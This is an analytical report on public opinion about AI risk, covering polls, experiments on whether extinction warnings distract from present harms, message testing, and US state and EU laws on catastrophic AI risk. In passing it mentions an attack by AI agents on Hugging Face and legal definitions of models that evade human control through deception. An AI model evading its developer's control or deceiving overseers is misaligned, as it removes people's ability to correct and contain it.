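Pollsters use different wording and samples, so it is better to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. The share of people telling Reuters and Ipsos that AI was harming society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The margin of error was three points, so the rise could easily be chance. Because the August poll also came after the Hugging Face attack, the comparison mostly measures any effect of the September warnings.

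The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Date of Pew survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
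| June 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came in the first half of 2023 or just after. The Pause letter and the extinction statement came out in those months, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT then, and the series doesn't show how much each contributed. The figure has barely changed in the three years since, although AI systems have improved enormously and the warnings have multiplied. However, the question is about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe and still give the same answer.

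Answers to other questions have changed more. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. The June survey came before the July break-in, so the break-in cannot explain that rise.

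The gap between the parties may have widened. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll in September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Some Republicans may have followed Trump, who spent part of that month arguing against a slowdown. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the widening is only a guess until one pollster repeats its question.

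### Concern without salience

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues, which leaves only about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI among their top issues. Most of the 6 per cent who ranked AI that highly therefore did not think extinction likely. People who thought extinction likely seem to have been hardly more inclined than anyone else to rank AI among their top issues, though the percentages are small and rounded, so this comparison is rough.

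It is probably too harsh to say that these voters don't care. Some may believe that extinction is likely but that nothing they vote for will prevent it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* when the Associated Press asked him about AI, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." His main worry was losing his job to a self-driving truck. Others may have told pollsters "likely" without having thought much about the question before.

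The 6 per cent figure predates the July break-in and the September warnings, so it may understate how prominent an issue AI had become by the midterm elections on 3 November. It could also overstate how many people would name AI unprompted. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, which requires them to think of an issue themselves.

The most visible AI issue in the midterm campaign was data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres had become prominent in major races. In ABC's October poll, 66 per cent of Americans opposed building new ones and 72 per cent opposed one in their own community, including 58 per cent of Republicans. People can object to a noisy building nearby without having any opinion about extinction, so votes won by opposing data centres are weak evidence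 that voters want action on catastrophic risk.

Jain thinks opinion could shift quickly once people see the effects of AI in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. This is plausible, but the Hugging Face attack caused no harm that most voters would have noticed.

### Which fears come first?

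ABC's pollsters asked people about several possible consequences of AI, and reported the share who saw a "high risk" of each.

| Possible consequence | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction ranks last by a wide margin, but a third of the public is still a large share to call something so extreme a "high risk". The phrase is ambiguous. Some people will have meant that extinction is probable, and others that even a small chance of it is intolerable.

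Poll results on this fear are especially sensitive to wording. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Three-quarters believed AI *could eventually* pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Two months earlier, 61 per cent of Americans had said it *could* threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). When The Argument asked whether extinction was *likely*, 27 per cent said yes. The lower figure seems closer to what most people mean by fear, because almost anyone can agree that something could happen eventually.

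Far more people worry about losing control of AI than about extinction when pollsters describe loss of control mildly. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 67 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would have consequences people could not control, nearly as many as the 71 per cent who worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. The AP-NORC poll also found about equal concern over control and jobs. But "human control" can cover anything from a runaway superintelligence to a chatbot that won't transfer a customer to a person, so these figures do not show how many Americans share Bengio's fears.

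A survey that asks about a fixed list of risks also misses worries about anything not on the list. The five risks that ABC reported do not include biological weapons, fraud or fake images, so the ranking can't show whether Americans fear hacking more than bioterrorism. When Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* let people answer in their own words, they often mentioned deepfakes, disinformation and the difficulty of telling what is real. Many also worried that people would stop thinking for themselves.

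### Two questions about slowing down

Support for a slowdown depended on the question in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked the same 1,277 people two versions. In Reuters's paraphrase of the questions, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing rather than a bad thing, while 73 per cent said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

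The second question is easier to agree with because it doesn't mention slowing down. Someone who thinks American companies can be both fast and careful could choose safety without wanting any delay. The first question does mention slowing down, and about a third of respondents were unsure or did not answer.

Other pollsters have also asked people to choose between caution and an unattractive alternative. In The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), respondents chose between getting AI right and rushing and risking mistakes. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025), the alternative to caution was rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

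| Poll | Choice offered | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2023 | Slow down or speed up | 72% | 8% |
| The Daily Beast, 2025 | Get it right, even if slower, or rush and risk mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach or rapid advancement | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| The Straits Times, September 2026 | Safe development or staying ahead | 73% | 23% |
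| The Straits Times, September 2026 | Slowing down is good or bad | 55% | 13% |

Support for a slowdown is 17 points lower in the last row than in the first, three years earlier. Differences in wording, in who was polled and in how easily people could say "not sure" are a more likely explanation than a real fall. A fall would be odd, since the companies themselves began asking for a slowdown in those years.

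None of these questions is about a ban. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence therefore can't count everyone who wants a slowdown as a supporter. The few who want to stop AI altogether are also a poor measure of support for the ban, because it would leave most existing AI alone.

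The public is less clear about who should act. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 61 per cent chose part of government, but they were split between state governments, Congress and the president. This left the technology industry as the most popular single answer, at 28 per cent. The overall preference for government seems consistent with the 2023 poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 82 per cent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Neither party has much of an advantage. In October, 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19 per cent the Republicans, and 49 per cent neither.

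### Experts and other countries

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about most of AI's effects. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew, 2025) compares 2024 surveys that put many of the same questions to the American public and to about 1,000 AI experts in the United States. Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. Over half of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Yet more than half of each group worried that the government would not regulate AI enough. People who choose to work on a technology tend to think well of it, so the experts' optimism does not come only from knowing more.

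The public and researchers may be closer on extinction. The median researcher in Grace's survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Someone with that view would probably not tell The Argument that extinction was likely, but might well tell ABC that the risk was high, since few people would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. Pollsters rarely ask the public for a probability, so it is difficult to compare the two groups directly.

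British opinion looks fairly similar to American opinion. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over. It found that 41 per cent were afraid of AI, 48 per cent would rather avoid it, and 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. Even so, 43 per cent expected to use AI in future, while 26 per cent did not.

People in some Asian countries are much more confident in their government's ability to regulate AI. In a KPMG study of 17 countries, published in February 2023 and summarised by Axios, confidence was 86 per cent in China, 70 per cent in India and 60 per cent in Singapore, compared with 49 per cent in the United States, 47 per cent in Japan and 45 per cent in Britain. The Chinese figure may be too high, because people there may not want to criticise their government to a pollster. The study is also older than nearly all the warnings.

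More recent surveys suggest that worry is not growing everywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos surveys of 30 countries, and in many of them the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. People in those countries used the same kinds of AI products and could read many of the same warnings, so neither the products nor the warnings can be enough on their own to make a public more pessimistic.

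## Do warnings of catastrophe move people, and do they distract from present harms?

Polls taken before and after a warning can't separate its effect from that of other events in between. Experiments are better suited to this because researchers decide who reads the warning. The results suggest that warnings of catastrophe reduce readers' concern about the harms AI already causes only slightly, if at all, and that extinction is one of the worst subjects for getting people to act.

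### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to speculative AI catastrophe reduces attention to present harms, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes and job loss. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016, before ChatGPT was released, and some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) made it again. One of them said that the vivid stories in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

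The argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms became prominent in 2023, after the extinction statement. That June, Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors thought such talk encouraged nations to race each other and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru told a conference the same month that the warnings were a diversion. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case in Scientific American. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later gave policymakers much the same advice, although the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

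The stronger version of these critics' argument concerns places where attention is scarce, such as a front page, a minister's diary or a legislature's calendar. It has three premises: attention is limited, warnings of catastrophe take up some of it, and that attention would otherwise have gone to present harms. The argument can hold even if people who hear about extinction still care about biased hiring software.

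The first premise is reasonable. In "Issue Competition and Attention Distraction" (1992), Jian-Hua Zhu found that the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit competed for the American public's attention. The second has support too, since newspapers and heads of government discussed extinction far more in 2023 than before. The third is much harder to establish. A story about extinction might replace one about discriminatory software, but it might equally replace one about a new phone, or lead an editor to commission more stories about AI of every kind.

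Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the distraction argument largely unsupported. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Pause letter.) They reconstruct it as claiming that talk of extinction has four effects: it attracts investment, gives executives control of the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus legislation on the future too. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives in other industries had long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. And politicians kept passing laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

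These replies respond well to the claim that present harms are being ignored. They don't answer the stronger claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from those harms, because attention to deepfakes can grow and still be less than it would have been without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some real trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

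### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract individual readers from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, run from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

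In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news stories in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

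In the first and third studies, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen.

| Study | How people rated immediate risks | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
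| 1 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P values account for the testing of 69 hypotheses, and researchers usually call a result significant when the value is below 0.05. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is significant. The only decrease, in perceived impact in the second study, narrowly missed significance and is the best evidence for distraction in the data.

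Hoes and Gilardi asked the impact question again in the third study and found a small rise. Participants in the second study had rated one randomly chosen risk of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. Based on the third study's figures, the true effect there was unlikely to be a fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale. A large distraction effect on readers is therefore hard to reconcile with these results, but a slight one is still possible.

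Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd because the question asked them to suppose that the outcome had occurred. Some may have let their doubts about whether extinction would happen affect how they rated its impact. American voters and AI experts gave more intuitive answers in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), rating existential risks as less likely than other risks but more damaging.

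### From readers to institutions

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Hoes was right to include "automatically", because the experiments can't rule out that such discussion distracts newspapers, ministries or legislatures.

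Hoes and Gilardi's published test of whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms uses participants' ratings of each risk, although some of the experiments also asked people to rank the risks. Ratings don't force a choice. A participant can give both extinction and discrimination eight out of ten, but editors have limited space and committees have limited time, so attention to one subject leaves less for others.

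The experiments were also brief. Participants read five headlines once, whereas officials and reporters encountered the subject for months. By February 2024 the control group had probably seen many such headlines elsewhere, so the experiments measured the effect of reading a few more.

Institutions can also amplify a small change in attention, because reporters follow other reporters and officials consult the experts who are in the news. Blake Richards and three co-authors similarly argued in Noema magazine in 2023 that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. They worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from subjects such as climate change and nuclear war, more than from AI's present harms. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals and questions them separately doesn't capture this process.

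A review article, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats the Zurich result as evidence that warnings of catastrophe don't distract individuals from present harms, but not as an answer to whether they divert funding, expertise or regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

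Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about institutions comes partly from an analysis of the months after the warnings of spring 2023. It examined internet searches, social media followings, grants and policy for signs that concern about catastrophe had displaced attention to present harms. Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. Foundations kept funding their organisations, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and privacy. The clearest sign of displacement came from the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe.

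These indicators are weak. Searches and follower counts show that the critics became better known, perhaps partly because they were arguing with people in the news, but not how regulators spent their time. ChatGPT was also making almost every AI subject more popular. The analysis tried to allow for this with a statistical model, in which greater interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were close to zero. But the model assumes that no hidden factor influenced both kinds of search, which is hard to believe when so much was happening in AI. The period studied was also less than a year, and foundations and governments often take longer than that to change their budgets.

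At least one prominent critic has changed his mind about the distraction argument. When the Zurich results came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that he had been wrong and had given up the argument more than a year earlier. He thought warnings of catastrophe had distracted neither individuals nor the groups that influence policy. In his view, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were unwilling to work together. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. A better test would track how legislators and regulators divided their time before and after a major warning, and compare that with a place where few people heard the warning.

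### Changing minds in a lecture hall

Warnings that don't distract people might still fail to persuade them. The headlines in Zurich had modest effects, but a longer and more personal argument could have larger ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

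About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs, and the other 54 did not change theirs. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

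The effect was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little.

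This audience was very unlike the public. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and most were already worried. By comparison, only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement about a global priority in a 2024 survey. The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The researchers were also the speaker and the moderator. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can shift some interested people a little, at least briefly.

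Advocates sometimes report much larger effects. In a pilot by Wilson, who favours public education about AI risk, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophe, and 79 per cent said it had made them more concerned. Such self-reports are unreliable because people can easily guess which answer the questioner wants. The Zurich experiments avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

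### Messages that might make people act

People can accept a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no lasting public mobilisation, and that campaigners should talk about nearer harms. They take the danger seriously, and two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

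A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, so nobody can rate every message highly.

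Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, existential risk came fourth of six, so the abstract overstates the result when it calls it the worst theme "across all demographics". Different people evidently respond to different messages, and *UK Compass*, a survey of the British public, finds that people's general outlook on AI predicts their response better than any single demographic trait.

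The method only compares the messages with one another, so extinction could come last even if it moved many people. The survey also measured which messages people found compelling, but did not ask them to act on any. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a British trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to change their approach. The lab randomly assigned people to read about different AI harms, measured their willingness to act, and gave them a real petition for AI regulation. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a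 quarter of all participants signed the petition.

The trial is probably the best available evidence on mobilisation because it combined random assignment with a real action, though signing a petition during a survey takes very little effort. The index only compares the themes, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people acted. If Social Change Lab kept to the eight groups planned in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, each group had a little over 400 people, enough to detect large differences between themes but perhaps not small ones.

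Jobs was the most effective theme in the American test, which did not include the environment, but came well behind the environment in the British test. Extinction came last in both, even though they used different methods, so its poor result is less likely to be due to one badly written message.

### Why extinction might be a poor rallying cry

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. The first, from terror management theory, is that reminders of death make people anxious, so they avoid the subject or cling more tightly to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore attract people's attention and then make them dismiss the argument.

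The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months will be 64 times as large after two years, but most people would intuitively guess far less. Scenarios such as AI 2027 may therefore feel unrealistic even if the arithmetic is sound.

The third explanation is that people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Few people can connect a superintelligence to theirs, but many can imagine losing a job, and parents can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Pause letter and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 when news broke about Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

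The third explanation fits the evidence best. Mortality avoidance fits poorly with the researchers' own results, since messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death but did better than those about existential risk. The public also responded strongly to Raine's story, which involved a death. Many Labs 4 (2022), a large replication project, also failed to reproduce one of the standard findings of terror management theory. People's poor intuition for growth is well documented, but the message test did not isolate its effect on beliefs about AI.

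Trippenbach and colleagues themselves discuss an awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with affecting both opinion and policy. They answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is plausible, but it means that the prospect of mass death can move people if they can picture it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with AI stories written in 2023, which suggests that what psychologists know about communicating other risks applies to AI too. The paper also cautions that vividness can go too far, as the series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

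Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, offers another explanation. In 1965 Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening versions made students more willing to say they would get vaccinated, but had little effect on whether they did. Adding a campus map and advice on planning the visit raised the vaccination rate from about 3 per cent to 28 per cent.

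Kim Witte built such findings into a theory in "Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals" (1992). People first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they ask whether the proposed remedy works and whether they can carry it out. If they answer yes to both, they try to deal with the danger. If they answer no to either, they try to deal with their fear, for example by not thinking about the threat. "Appealing to Fear" (2015), a review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 127 articles and found that fear appeals usually work, and work better when they tell people what to do. It found no circumstances in which they backfired, which is a problem for both Witte's theory and the claim that talk of death drives people away.

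Most of that research concerned health, where the remedy is often something one person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated. The proposed remedies for extinction risk are international bans and agreements between rival powers, and a reader might only be able to sign a petition or write to a politician. The truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI was in the position in which Witte would expect people to turn away.

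Local campaigns against data centres offer a much clearer remedy than extinction warnings do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts a petition of over 1,800 signatures, which stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, with PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching through London takes far more effort than signing a petition. But the town's residents could see the problem, knew who would decide, and had good reason to think their signatures might matter. A trial that gave everyone the same extinction warning, but only half of them a believable remedy, could show how much of the warning's weakness comes from lacking a remedy.

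### The warnings of autumn 2026

The warnings of September 2026 were a rough test of these ideas outside the laboratory. Earlier that year, campaigners still treated awareness as the main problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that AI safety groups were turning to social video after a decade of trying to persuade elite institutions, and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public". Then Jacob Coxon's posts drew a huge number of views within days, so fear of death evidently did not stop people from looking at them.

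Later events seem to fit better with Trippenbach and colleagues' expectation that blunt warnings would catch the public's attention and then have little lasting effect. Polls barely moved, and the midterm campaign was more about data centres than extinction.

This was an imperfect test, though, because the warnings came from industry insiders soon after a real attack by AI agents. Nobody can tell how an extinction message would have done without the attack or the insiders. There was also no campaign of similar size about jobs or children to compare with the warnings. The polls mostly measured attitudes, whereas the argument is about whether warnings lead people to act.

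A warning can also affect policy without mobilising the public, as it did in Britain in 2023. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* doubts extinction as a public message, but credits a three-person team at ControlAI with using catastrophic risk to persuade over a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Politicians can ask questions, hear the whole argument and propose a law, so they may not feel as helpless as an ordinary reader. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that private persuasion is not enough when the industry is lobbying hard and the administration is sympathetic to it. That may well be true of Washington, but a survey of which messages people find compelling can't test a claim about political power.

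## Which AI laws are written around catastrophe?

By September 2026, three American states had passed laws about catastrophic risk from AI, and the European Union had placed similar requirements on developers of the most capable models. Legislators turned warnings about AI into events a court could recognise, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or a model that evades its developer's control. None of the laws defines its harm as human extinction. The laws mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, but it is debatable whether a developer would have to report something like the attack on Hugging Face.

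### How catastrophe got into the statute book

President Biden's order of October 2023 applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Nobody could reliably measure these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Developers had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to describe their training plans, security and safety test results, but could still release any model. President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent reporting rule.

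California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, kept the figure of 10²⁶ but went much further. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and required them to be able to shut the model down completely. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement the year before, co-sponsored the bill.

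Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it would impose stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a milder successor. SB 53 also relies on the 10²⁶ threshold, so Newsom can't have considered that measure unacceptable in itself. The two bills differ mainly in what they require developers to do.

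The California legislature explained in the text of SB 53 that it was concerned about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The statute is reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. This is good evidence that the people who wrote the law had these dangers in mind, though a law's stated reasons are not always why legislators voted for it.

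New York and Illinois then borrowed California's wording. New York's legislature passed its own RAISE Act in June 2025, but the final deal replaced much of the text with language similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois adopted SB 315 in May 2026, with a definition of catastrophic risk that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical to California's. An Illinois General Assembly bill also repeated California's prediction that smaller companies' models might one day need their own law.

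| Measure | Harm | Who is covered | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | "Serious risk" to security, the economy or public health | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, or over 10²³ if mainly on biological data | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | "Critical harm": mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with limited oversight | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Never (vetoed) |
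| SB 53, California | "Catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 |
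| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | None defined | AI auditors | 1 January 2027; compulsory registration from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk": large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models | Developers of general-purpose models, presumed to qualify above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### What the definitions include

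Under the three state laws, an incident counts as catastrophic only if the model contributes to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

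The size requirement is low compared with extinction, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, but high compared with anything AI agents are known to have done. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a "substantially similar form". This second exception is central to the argument about bioweapons, because AI companies have defended their chatbots' answers by pointing out that the information was already public. A court would have to decide whether facts scattered across fifty papers are substantially similar to one clear set of instructions.

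The EU's definition is wider and vaguer. It has no casualty figure and includes harm to fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination could qualify. The European Commission's July 2025 code of practice narrows the focus in practice. Developers who follow it must assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

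### What developers must do

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Any developer above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

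New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have nearly the same duties but give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois act also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Auditors can have no financial stake in the company and must be able to see unredacted documents.

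Fines under SB 53 cannot exceed $1 million per violation. New York and the Illinois General Assembly allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, these fines apply only to large developers, for which $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A smaller company that trained a very big model would have to report incidents but would not face these fines for failing to report them.

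The EU requires developers to test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is a far more serious penalty than any in the American laws.

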